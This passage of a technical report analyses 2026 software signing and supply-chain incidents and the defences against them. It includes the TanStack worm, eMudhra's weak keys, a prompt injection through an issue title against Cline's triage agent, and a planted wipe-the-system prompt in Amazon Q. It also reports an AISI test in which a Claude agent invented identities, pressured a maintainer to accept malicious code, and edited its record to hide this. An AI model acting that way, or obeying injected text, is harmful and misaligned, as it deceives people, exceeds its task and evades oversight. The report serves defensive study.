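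The attacked company usually writes the most detailed account of an incident. When it says it found no misuse, misuse may still have occurred in places it could not check. The same limits apply to reports of hijacked build systems and tampered instructions.

### OpenAI's two certificate changes in 2026

OpenAI had to replace the certificates that identify its apps, including the coding agent Codex, twice in the spring of 2026. It reported that "certificates" were exposed, but the danger comes from the private key that developers store with a certificate. The certificate itself is public and is included in every copy of an app. A thief with the private key could sign a fake Codex that a Mac would attribute to OpenAI, but would still have to get people to download it.

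The April case began with Axios, a JavaScript library for communicating with servers that has around 100 million downloads a week, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach*. On March 31, attackers who had hijacked its maintainer's account published two versions containing a backdoor. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. The malicious versions were online for three hours, CPO Magazine reports, and in that time the automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them.

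OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the signing key, based on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of the job's steps. The company gives no timings, so outsiders can't check this. It treated the key as stolen anyway, which was sensible because, if its conclusion was wrong, attackers could have signed software as OpenAI.

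OpenAI blames two settings in the workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to new code, instead of an exact commit. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day wait, which did well in Santos-Grueiro's replay of past attacks, would have kept out the release, which disappeared after three hours.

In May, malicious packages from the TanStack compromise infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers reached a limited set of internal source code repositories, which held signing certificates, and took "limited credential material" from them. After April, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum package age and provenance checks, but these two devices didn't have the new settings yet. Of the two measures, the minimum age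 is presumably the one that would have helped, since the malicious packages carried valid provenance.

| | April case | May case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the attackers got in | The workflow that signs Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| Products | ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser, all for macOS | Apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android |
| Disclosure | April 10, ten days after the malware ran | May 13 |
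| Full revocation of the Mac certificate | May 8, four weeks after disclosure | June 12, 30 days after disclosure |
| Misuse that OpenAI found | None | None |

People who updated their Mac apps by the first deadline learned five days later that they had to do it again.

OpenAI does not say whether the attackers took the signing keys in May. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) calls the certificates "stolen", which goes further than OpenAI's account. The bigger lesson may be where the keys were. In April, malware could reach a key because a signing job needed it, whereas in May, keys were stored in repositories that ordinary staff devices could read.

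### Why revocation took a month

Revoking a certificate means declaring it invalid before its expiry date. According to OpenAI, once the old Mac certificate is fully revoked, macOS blocks new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it. That includes OpenAI's genuine apps, so the company gave people about a month to update first. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

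Apple's notarisation made the delay less risky. A developer who distributes a Mac app outside Apple's store sends the signed app to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, macOS refuses to open a downloaded app without this approval, so most Macs will block an app signed by a thief who has only the signing key.

But in April the compromised workflow held OpenAI's notarisation material as well as its signing certificate. A thief with both could have submitted malware to Apple in OpenAI's name until OpenAI and Apple stopped new notarisations under the old certificate. So the protection during those four weeks came from that block and OpenAI's review of every notarisation made with the old material, which found only ones it expected. A user who clicked past the warning could still have opened a fake app.

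Notarisation covers only Macs. Windows does not require Microsoft to approve every program, so a thief with OpenAI's Windows key could have signed malware on a private computer without leaving any record. OpenAI says it has found no malicious software signed with any of its certificates, but this is weaker evidence for Windows than for macOS because there was no complete list of signed Windows programs to check.

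DigiCert, a large certification authority, could revoke certificates much faster than OpenAI in a case that became public the same spring. An attacker sent its support staff malware disguised as a customer's screenshot and used their access to collect code-signing certificates that customers had ordered but not yet received. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, each within 24 hours of discovery, including 27 that it tied to the attacker. Hardly any legitimate software can have depended on certificates that customers had not yet received, whereas OpenAI's certificate was on apps that people used every day.

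### Which old signatures survive

A key can be revoked without invalidating everything it signed. When the shop signs its harness, it can send a digest of the signature to a time-stamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. If somebody later steals the shop's key, a verifier can keep accepting signatures time-stamped before the theft.

Suppose a thief copies the key on June 10. The shop finds out on June 20 and revokes the certificate with effect from June 10. Its server, which requires trusted timestamps, then decides as follows:

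| What the server receives | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The harness from June 5, with a timestamp | Accepts |
| The shop's own bug fix from June 15, with a timestamp | Rejects, so the shop has to sign it again with a new key |
| The thief's program from June 16, with a timestamp | Rejects |
| The thief's program with "June 5" typed into the file and no timestamp | Rejects |
| A genuine harness from May that the shop never timestamped | Rejects |

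The revocation date is hard to choose. If the thief had been inside since May, a revocation date of June 10 would leave a month of forgeries valid. An earlier date is safer but makes the shop re-sign more of its own releases. DigiCert found one infected machine within a day but missed another for almost two weeks, so the date a company notices an attacker is a poor guide to when the attacker arrived.

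A verifier also has to learn about the revocation. According to Mozilla, lists of revoked website certificates grew so large that browsers stopped downloading them, and the online service for checking a single certificate was so unreliable that browsers accepted the certificate when they got no answer. Browser makers now send out short central lists themselves. The shop can similarly notify its server by publishing a new TUF root file that removes the stolen key, though the freeze attacks described earlier could keep the server from seeing the new file.

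After a signing key is stolen, someone has to find out what the thief signed with it. A stolen key works on any computer, so its owner's records don't include the thief's signatures. DigiCert's investigators found 16 of the 27 certificates tied to the attacker, and outsiders reported the other 11 after linking them to malware. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher pressed the matter, because this also led it to the second infected machine.

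### Replacing a trust anchor

A stolen developer's key endangers one company's products, while a weak key at a certification authority can endanger anyone whose computer trusts that authority. Fixing the weakness means changing software on all of those computers.

eMudhra, an Indian certification authority, generated 16 keys in April 2025 inside hardware security modules, devices built to keep private keys from leaving them. It planned to move the keys to another manufacturer's modules, and its staff wrote a script for the transfer. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that one line of the script cut some of the private keys down to their leading byte. The resulting keys were all numbers below 256, so anyone could find them by trying every possibility. One was the number 4.

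Eight certificates carried the weak keys. They were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits, because nobody tested whether the keys were strong, and the rules that browser makers set did not require it. An outside researcher reported the problem on October 17, 2026. After that, how quickly a computer stopped trusting the certificates depended on the software:

| Software | When it stopped trusting the weak certificates |
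| --- | --- |
| Chrome and Firefox | Within hours |
| Apple's own apps and frameworks | October 19 |
| Microsoft's software | October 20 |
| `curl` and similar command-line tools on recent versions of macOS | November 9 |
| The same tools on macOS 10.15 to 14 | November 20 |
| The same tools on older versions | Only when the owner edits a file by hand |
| Programs written in Go | Only when the developer rebuilds them |

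The dates for browsers and platforms come from The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*, and those for the Mac tools come from *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (hoakley, 2026).

The slow rows matter for agents because agents often run as server programs that use command-line tools, Go libraries and system images with their own saved lists of certificate authorities. If the refund agent's image dates from September, its payment tool could still trust a fake website certificate that every browser in the office rejects. The shop has to rebuild the image, which is easy to forget when the browsers updated automatically long ago. Two of the eight weak certificates were for code signing, and Microsoft's systems trusted them.

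Google found no website certificates from the weak authorities in the public logs, according to The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*. This is good evidence that the authorities weren't misused against browsers that require logging, but weaker evidence for tools that accept unlogged certificates. It doesn't cover code signing, because Windows doesn't require code-signing certificates to be publicly logged.

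Removing a certificate authority also hurts its honest customers. Microsoft decided to remove eMudhra's ten remaining roots starting November 16, so customers who relied on them needed new certificates. Removal can be accidental, as when Microsoft's antivirus program mistook genuine DigiCert root certificates for malware in the spring and deleted them from some Windows machines. The shop can avoid both problems for its own files by having the server check the harness, skills and policy against only the shop's root key, not the operating system's list.

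### Stealing a key or borrowing a login

With keyless signing, the OpenAI workflow in the April case would have held no long-lived key to steal. The malicious Axios code might still have requested an identity token from the build platform, obtained a ten-minute certificate and signed something as OpenAI's workflow. But it would have had to do this while the job was running, and any verifier that requires an entry in the public log would have rejected an unlogged signature.

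The TanStack attackers hijacked login tokens inside the project's release process, according to Paganini, so there was no stolen signing key to revoke.

Recovery is therefore different. If an intruder had signed through the shop's `release.yml`, the forgeries would carry the same identity as the shop's genuine releases, so its server couldn't reject that identity without rejecting the genuine releases too. The shop would have to shut the intruder out, search the log for entries that match no planned release, and have the server refuse those digests. This takes some work, but the log gives the shop the list that DigiCert lacked.

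Keyless signing isn't an option for every product. Mac developers, for example, are expected to sign with a certificate issued by Apple, which requires a long-lived private key. A reasonable compromise is a separate signing service that keeps the key in a hardware module and signs on request. Malware in the build can then misuse the key during the break-in but can't copy it. The service should also decide which requests to accept and keep its own record of them, because otherwise an intruder's requests can't be told apart from legitimate ones.

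### When the algorithm weakens

The attacks described so far depend on a stolen key, a borrowed login or a mistake. If a signature algorithm itself weakens, an attacker can work from the public key, however carefully the owner guards the private one.

The security of RSA, one of the most widely used signature algorithms, depends on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds them can compute the private key. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number with the help of Devin, the company's coding agent. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly 414,000 dollars, and Lu used a known method in heavily optimised software.

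Security ratings give a rough estimate of how much computation the same method would need for larger keys. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes about 2^74 steps. The usual ratings are 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key and 112 bits for a 2,048-bit key.

```
1,024-bit key:  2^(80 − 74)  = 64 times the work, or about 26 million dollars
2,048-bit key:  2^(112 − 74) = about 275 billion times the work
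```

A government or a large company could afford the first cost, but nobody could afford the second, so Lu's result does not threaten 2,048-bit keys unless somebody finds a better method.

According to the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), Google DeepMind's agents, working with university researchers, found a way to forge certain 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that factoring would take. The attacker has to control about half or more of the block being signed. Keys of 2,048 bits and above are not at risk from this method.

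Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes research on devices that apply an RSA key to any number they receive, a mode found in some hardware modules and code-signing pipelines. By sending such a device billions of requests, an attacker can cut the work of breaking a 2,048-bit key from 2^112 steps to 2^90. That is still far too much computation to be practical, but the reduction is a good reason to limit and count the requests a signing service accepts.

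On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether signatures are affected. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

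### Trust anchors that have to last

When a trust anchor moves to new keys, the order of the steps matters more than the exact date. In TUF, the holders of the old root keys sign the file that introduces the new ones, which works only while nobody can forge an old signature. Once attackers can, servers can't tell a forged root file from a genuine one, and the shop would have to install the new root on every server by hand. A server that was switched off throughout the change has the same problem when it comes back, because it must first work through the old root files.

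An attacker can also forge a timestamp from before the break if the time-stamping service signed with the broken algorithm. An organisation that needs its old signatures to stay trustworthy has to add timestamps that use a new algorithm before the old ones can be forged. In keyless signing, the short-lived keys are less of a risk, since a forger who recovered one would also need a timestamp from the ten minutes when its certificate was valid. The long-lived keys of the certification authority, log and time-stamping services are the ones to replace first.

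Trust anchors built into hardware are the hardest to change. On December 2, the US National Security Agency warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust use algorithms that "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that buying the wrong equipment now could mean replacing it later (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). Remote attestation depends on keys of this kind, so a shop that buys servers to protect its payment credentials should ask the maker which algorithm signs the attestation reports and whether an update can change it.

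In its advisory for national security systems and defence contractors, the agency tells organisations to list where they use cryptography, create new roots of trust, reissue certificates, and re-sign software and firmware. It specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures, the strongest setting of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* summarises the steps. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that can't run them are to be phased out by 2030. None of this binds the refund shop, though its suppliers may well follow it.

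The new algorithms have had less testing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Later research from the company raised theoretical questions about the family of mathematics behind ML-DSA. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that this attack fell far short of breaking the standards, and advised organisations to keep migrating and to use the highest security levels available.

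So the shop shouldn't rely only on one new algorithm either. It could give the root role two keys, one for the old algorithm and one for the new, and have the server require a valid signature from each. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms. If one failed, the shop could replace it by issuing a new root file, which the other would still protect.

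## Incidents in which the build or release system was compromised

A strong signing key doesn't protect users if the program already contains malicious code when the company signs it. In the best-known example, intruders altered the build system of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, so that it added a backdoor to the company's Orion product. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates with its genuine certificate, and thousands of customers installed them in 2020.

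Many open-source projects now build on hosted platforms and publish without a stored password, which leaves fewer credentials to steal. In 2026, attackers targeted the release workflows.

### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to OSV's public advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). One of the packages has more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to the security firm Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

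Installing an infected version of a package ran a program that collected cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and server login keys. If the victim maintained other packages, the program published infected versions of those too, and it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that it also planted itself in Claude Code's settings so it would run again later. On some machines, it could try to delete the user's files if somebody revoked the stolen GitHub token, so victims had to remove the program before following the usual advice to revoke tokens at once.

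TanStack's *Postmortem* describes an attack that began with a pull request, a proposed change that any GitHub user can submit. The project's main checks don't run on a stranger's proposal until a maintainer approves them, and nobody did. But another job, which measured how a change affected package size, started automatically and ran the attacker's code. The job's read-only restriction didn't cover the project's cache, so the job could still write to this store of downloaded files, which later jobs reuse to save time. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it 42 minutes after opening it, so anyone who looked at it later saw a proposal that changed no files.

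Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated, harmless changes. Each merge started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache.

| Stage | What happened | Guarantee that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | A stranger's code ran with some of the project's own privileges | Outside code gets no privileges until a maintainer approves it |
| Cache | That code altered files that the release workflow would reuse | One build can't affect another |
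| Build | Malware from the cache took the release workflow's login token | Build steps can't reach the signing identity |
| Publishing | The malware uploaded the packages itself, and the workflow's own publishing step never ran | A login from the release workflow means the workflow made the release as designed |
| Installation | Users received malicious packages with valid provenance | None, because provenance doesn't promise harmless code |

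TanStack concludes that the attack needed the automatic job, the shared cache and the exposed token together, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it.

The project had no alerts on its own releases and heard about the attack from outside researchers. According to its summary, the researchers detected the packages within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious upload. The maintainers couldn't delete most of the packages because npm doesn't allow deletion once other packages depend on them. They marked the versions as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't block installation, and waited for npm to remove the files.

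The malware broke TanStack's tests, which made the attack easy to notice. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The stolen credentials led to further break-ins, including one at OpenAI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion there was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

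### Did the packages have Level 3 provenance?

StepSecurity, a security firm that analysed the attack early, said the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. If so, SLSA's strictest build level failed to stop an attack it is meant to prevent.

The SLSA project disagrees, and its analysis is convincing. npm's default provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from one another. The attack broke three of the isolation rules that Level 3 adds: one build poisoned a cache that another used, the release build exposed its signing identity, and the attacker's code carried over into a later build.

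A platform that met SLSA Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache, so the attack isn't a reason to avoid adopting Level 3. But Level 3 wouldn't have fixed the job that ran a stranger's code. SLSA's rules don't cover that flaw, which could have exposed other secrets.

StepSecurity was right on the more general point that a compromised build step can produce a malicious package with a valid attestation. SLSA is also a little generous in calling the TanStack records accurate. The certificates named the workflow that was running, but at Level 2, malware in the build job could have influenced other parts of the record.

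A careful user's checks on the malicious packages would have gone like this:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The signature, certificate and log entry are valid | Passes |
| The repository, workflow and branch are the expected ones | Passes |
| The build platform is the expected one | Passes |
| The build platform meets Level 3 | Fails, as would genuine releases built the same way |
| The workflow run that published the package succeeded | Fails |

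Standard verification tools don't perform the last check, which is whether the release run succeeded. Packages appeared on npm during both release runs, but the runs ended in failure because the malware had broken the tests. An attacker who left the tests intact would have passed that check too.

### Malicious code in the source itself

The TanStack packages contained code that wasn't in the project's main branch. Later in 2026, attackers put their code into the repositories and let the release workflows publish it.

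Around the start of June, more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services shipped a program that steals passwords. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm accepted releases from any branch whose workflow had the right file name, so protecting the main branch did not stop the attack. The provenance correctly recorded a throwaway branch, but nobody checked it. The shop's server, which compares the branch with an expected value, would have rejected these packages.

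That comparison wouldn't have helped in August, when somebody took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million downloads a week. The attacker pushed malicious code straight to the main branch and made a release. *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an SC Media opinion column, says the infection reached more than 1,280 packages within hours.

A smaller attack in September targeted a component that agents use directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious release of `dforge-mcp`, an MCP tool server, that remained the latest version for about 35 minutes. The attacker used a maintainer's account to change the release workflow so that any push to the main branch would publish a new version. The release had valid provenance, which identified the attacker's commit as its source.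 The malicious code ran when somebody started the tool server, not during installation. Turning off installation scripts, which the TanStack advisory suggests as a temporary measure, would therefore not have stopped it.

Users of keyv and `dforge-mcp` would have needed evidence about the source, such as a signed record that a second person had approved the change. Many small projects have only one maintainer and can't provide such a record. An organization that required one would have to do without their packages or review each release itself.

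### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline is a coding agent with a command-line version that developers install from npm. In December 2025, its makers set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues users post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands, so a stranger could put instructions in an issue's title and have the agent carry them out. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

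The sorting agent had little access to the repository itself. But as at TanStack, it shared a cache with a release workflow. That workflow released Cline's nightly test versions and held the credentials for publishing them. Khan, who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials had the same access as the production credentials.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 21, 2025 | Cline turns on the sorting agent |
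| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and Cline doesn't act on the report |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | By this time, Cline has published a clean version and revoked the token |

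Cline had checked its work on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear there. The company now tests old credentials to confirm they no longer work.

The main program in version 2.3.0 was byte-identical to the previous release, but the attacker had added one line that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. Rizwan's statement that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk is too reassuring. A blog post cited in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access and puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. OpenClaw also did worst in Wang and colleagues' tests of malicious skills.

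No signature check could have warned those users, because Cline didn't publish provenance until version 2.4.0. It now publishes only through its release workflow, without a stored token. That change would have made the token mistake harmless, but it wouldn't have closed the route through the sorting agent, because malware in the release workflow could have used the workflow's login, as it did at TanStack three months later. Cline closed that route separately by removing the sorting agent and the caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

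### A repository name that anyone could claim

Cline's new method, trusted publishing, depends on npm correctly identifying the repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm had identified some repositories only by name.

GitHub gives each repository a permanent number as well as a name, and its tokens contain both. Lakshmanan (2026), in *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, explains that npm ignored the number until a repository had published a version. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it, and later renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. Someone else could then register that name and publish the package without stealing anything.

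Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) gives Bloom's figure of more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package, and the resulting package had valid provenance. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw.

A user would find the provenance of such a release hard to judge, because it would name the attacker's repository, which has the same name as the maintainer's old one. A server that checked for the old name would accept the release, while one that checked for the new name would reject it. The shop can avoid the problem by recording the repository's permanent number along with its name, wherever the provenance includes that number.

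GitHub, which owns npm, already knew about this type of problem. In April 2026 it announced a fix for cloud services that accept logins from GitHub workflows, where a new owner of an old name could also have gained access. The fix added the permanent numbers to those logins, starting with repositories created after June 18 (GitHub, 2026). Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub fixed it on October 2. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say whether arrangements that had published before the change got the same protection.

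Bloom argues that coding agents make such flaws more dangerous. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed to takeover, though there is no report that anyone had taken it over. The estimates come from a company that sells security products, but the general point is reasonable, since nobody has time to look up who maintains each package when an agent installs ten a day.

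### When the contributor is an AI

In the attacks described so far, people wrote the malicious code or stole the logins. In July 2026, an AI model tried to get its own malicious code accepted by a real project.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, though most of the incidents were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

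In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

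Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it was trying to complete its task, which a faulty prompt made look impossible in some runs, but agents also behaved this way when the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. The episode shows that a model can do this, but gives little evidence of how often a model would in ordinary use.

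If the project had required two-person review and kept signed records of it, as at SLSA's highest source level, the records would have dealt with some of the agent's methods and missed others:

| What the agent did | What the review records would have shown |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted code from an invented account | A contribution from somebody the project had not authorised, like most contributions to open-source projects |
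| Had other invented accounts support the change | No valid approval, because only people the project has authorised count |
| Edited its earlier activity | Probably nothing, because the records cover accepted changes to the code and not the discussion around them |
| Pressed a real maintainer to approve | If it had worked, one ordinary approval, with a second still missing |

The rule for counting approvals is the useful part because it excludes approvals from invented supporters. But a maintainer who sees three of them asking for the same fix may still review it less carefully, and the approval record would look the same as after a careful review.

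The signed session logs that Kainan and Hershman propose would have exposed the plan, and AISI's investigators relied on transcripts of the runs. A project can ask its own staff for session logs. But whoever runs an agent also produces its log, and a stranger who is hiding something won't attach an honest one. The project has no practical way to check a stranger's log.

The author name on a commit doesn't reliably show whether an AI wrote it, because anyone can type any name in that field. The TanStack attacker listed the author of the malicious commit as "claude", with an invented address. A project that wants to know whether an AI wrote something has to rely on the submitting account instead, but that account can also be fake, as those of AISI's agent were.

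Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack has considered accepting pull requests only by invitation. This rule would have stopped both the attack on TanStack and an approach like the AISI agent's. It would also turn away honest strangers, including the person whose small bug fix a TanStack maintainer was merging when the attack was triggered.

### Four remedies and what they cost

None of the commonly proposed remedies covers all of these cases. In the table, "account takeover" means the attacks on keyv and `dforge-mcp`.

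| Remedy | TanStack | Cline | Account takeover | Claimed repository name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated builds | Prevents the attack | Prevents the theft of the token, but not its use | No effect | No effect |
| Independent rebuilding and comparison | Detects it | Detects it | No effect, because the malicious code is in the source | Detects it only if the rebuilder uses the maintainer's real repository |
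| One-day wait before installing | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it if somebody reports it in time | Avoids it if somebody reports it in time |
| Monitoring by the maintainers | Detects a release from a failed run | Detects a release with no run at all | Detects it if the maintainer notices an unplanned release | Detects it if the maintainer notices an unplanned release |

The main drawback of isolated builds is that they take longer. Without a shared cache, every release has to download its libraries again, and the poisoned cache entry at TanStack was 1.1 gigabytes. For the shop, which might release its harness once a week, a few extra minutes hardly matter. A project that builds hundreds of times a day could keep the cache for tests and drop it only for releases. On GitHub, the project should also confirm that the shared workflow it uses to reach Level 3 doesn't load the repository's cache.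 The shop can't do any of this for its suppliers.

In **independent rebuilding**, another party builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the results. This works well against malware that enters during the build, because the second build doesn't use the first one's cache. It doesn't work if both builds use the same malicious library.

The main drawback of checking packages against rebuilt copies is false alarms. Solarin and colleagues couldn't match about half of the npm packages that had provenance and most of those that didn't, and nearly all of these mismatches were presumably harmless. A server that rejected every mismatch would be unusable. Raising an alarm only when a package that has always matched stops matching is more practical, though this protects only projects whose builds can be reproduced. The comparison also has to cover installation settings,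 since in Cline's case the program itself hadn't changed. A user can also install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, but then has to trust the rebuilder.

A one-day wait before installing new releases takes the shop almost no work to set up. It would have kept out the bad TanStack and Cline releases, and it kept out most of the malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's replay. The wait also delays security fixes, so the shop needs a way to let a specific version through early and someone to decide when to use it.

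Cline's compromised version 2.3.0 became a day old about eight hours before the clean version 2.4.0 did. During those hours, an installer that picked the newest version more than a day old would have chosen 2.3.0, unless it also skipped versions that the maintainers had deprecated.

Waiting to install new packages may still work if everybody does it, because researchers who examine new packages don't need victims to discover malware. They found the TanStack malware in about half an hour. Waiting gives much less protection against code that does nothing suspicious for its first week.

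**Release monitoring** requires somebody to respond. The attacker published Cline's bad version at 3:26 in the morning, when a volunteer project rarely has anybody on call. The TanStack maintainers were already responding by about 20:00, some 40 minutes after the first upload, so an immediate alert would have saved them at most that time. SLSA's suggestion that an alert on releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours therefore seems too optimistic. Much of the later delay came from npm's rule against deleting packages that others depend on.

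Registries can also hold a release until somebody approves it. TanStack listed the lack of such review in trusted publishing among the problems it found. npm now lets maintainers stage a release for approval, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says they can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. Staged publishing would have stopped the TanStack malware from publishing on its own if the workflow's token could only stage releases. It adds a manual step to every release, and an intruder who has taken over the maintainer's account may also be able to approve the release.

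According to InfoQ (2026), npm also slows down account takeovers by making its most important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code. An honest maintainer who uses a recovery code after losing a phone has to wait just as long, even to publish an urgent security fix.

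## Incidents involving instructions, configuration and policy

Waiting periods and isolated builds protect packages, but much of what controls an agent's behavior never goes through a package registry. A company can change a system prompt on its own servers within seconds, and a coding agent reads instructions from whatever folder it starts in. Known failures include an insider's edit, an outsider's text in an official release, skills that became malicious after installation, files that nobody had signed, and an authentic but faulty update.

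### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and admitted that somebody had got around its review process for prompt changes. IT-Online dates the change to May 14 and quotes xAI as saying it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they avoided the review.

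Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored certain sources in February.

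xAI described a review and no signatures. A signed and versioned prompt would have stopped the change only if Grok's servers refused any prompt without a reviewer's signature, and if the person who got around the review could neither sign nor switch off the check. If a release system simply signs whatever is in the prompt store, the altered prompt gets a valid signature too. The signature would then at most help investigators work out when the change arrived.

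Publishing the prompts has a similar weakness. Someone who can change the live prompt without review can leave the GitHub copy unchanged, so outsiders would keep reading the old text. xAI could also publish a digest of every prompt its servers load, much as Meta does for WhatsApp. An unexplained digest would then stand out, as long as the person making the change couldn't stop the servers from reporting it.

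Two months later Grok failed again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a July 7 update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back deprecated instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. This time nobody seems to have evaded a review, but a reviewer who looked only at the code change could easily have missed that it would bring back the old instructions.

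A digest check on the complete text that reached the model would have caught the July fault, because that text no longer matched the approved version. Signing the code and the prompt file separately might not have caught it. The refund agent's harness should therefore assemble the full prompt, including every inserted passage, and then compare the prompt's digest with that of the approved version.

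### A stranger's instructions in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant, available as an extension to the editor VS Code. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that a hacker who wanted to expose the product's weaknesses added a prompt to the assistant's public repository on July 13, 2025, telling the agent to wipe the user's system. Four days later, AWS released the prompt in version 1.84.0 of the extension, which had about a million users.

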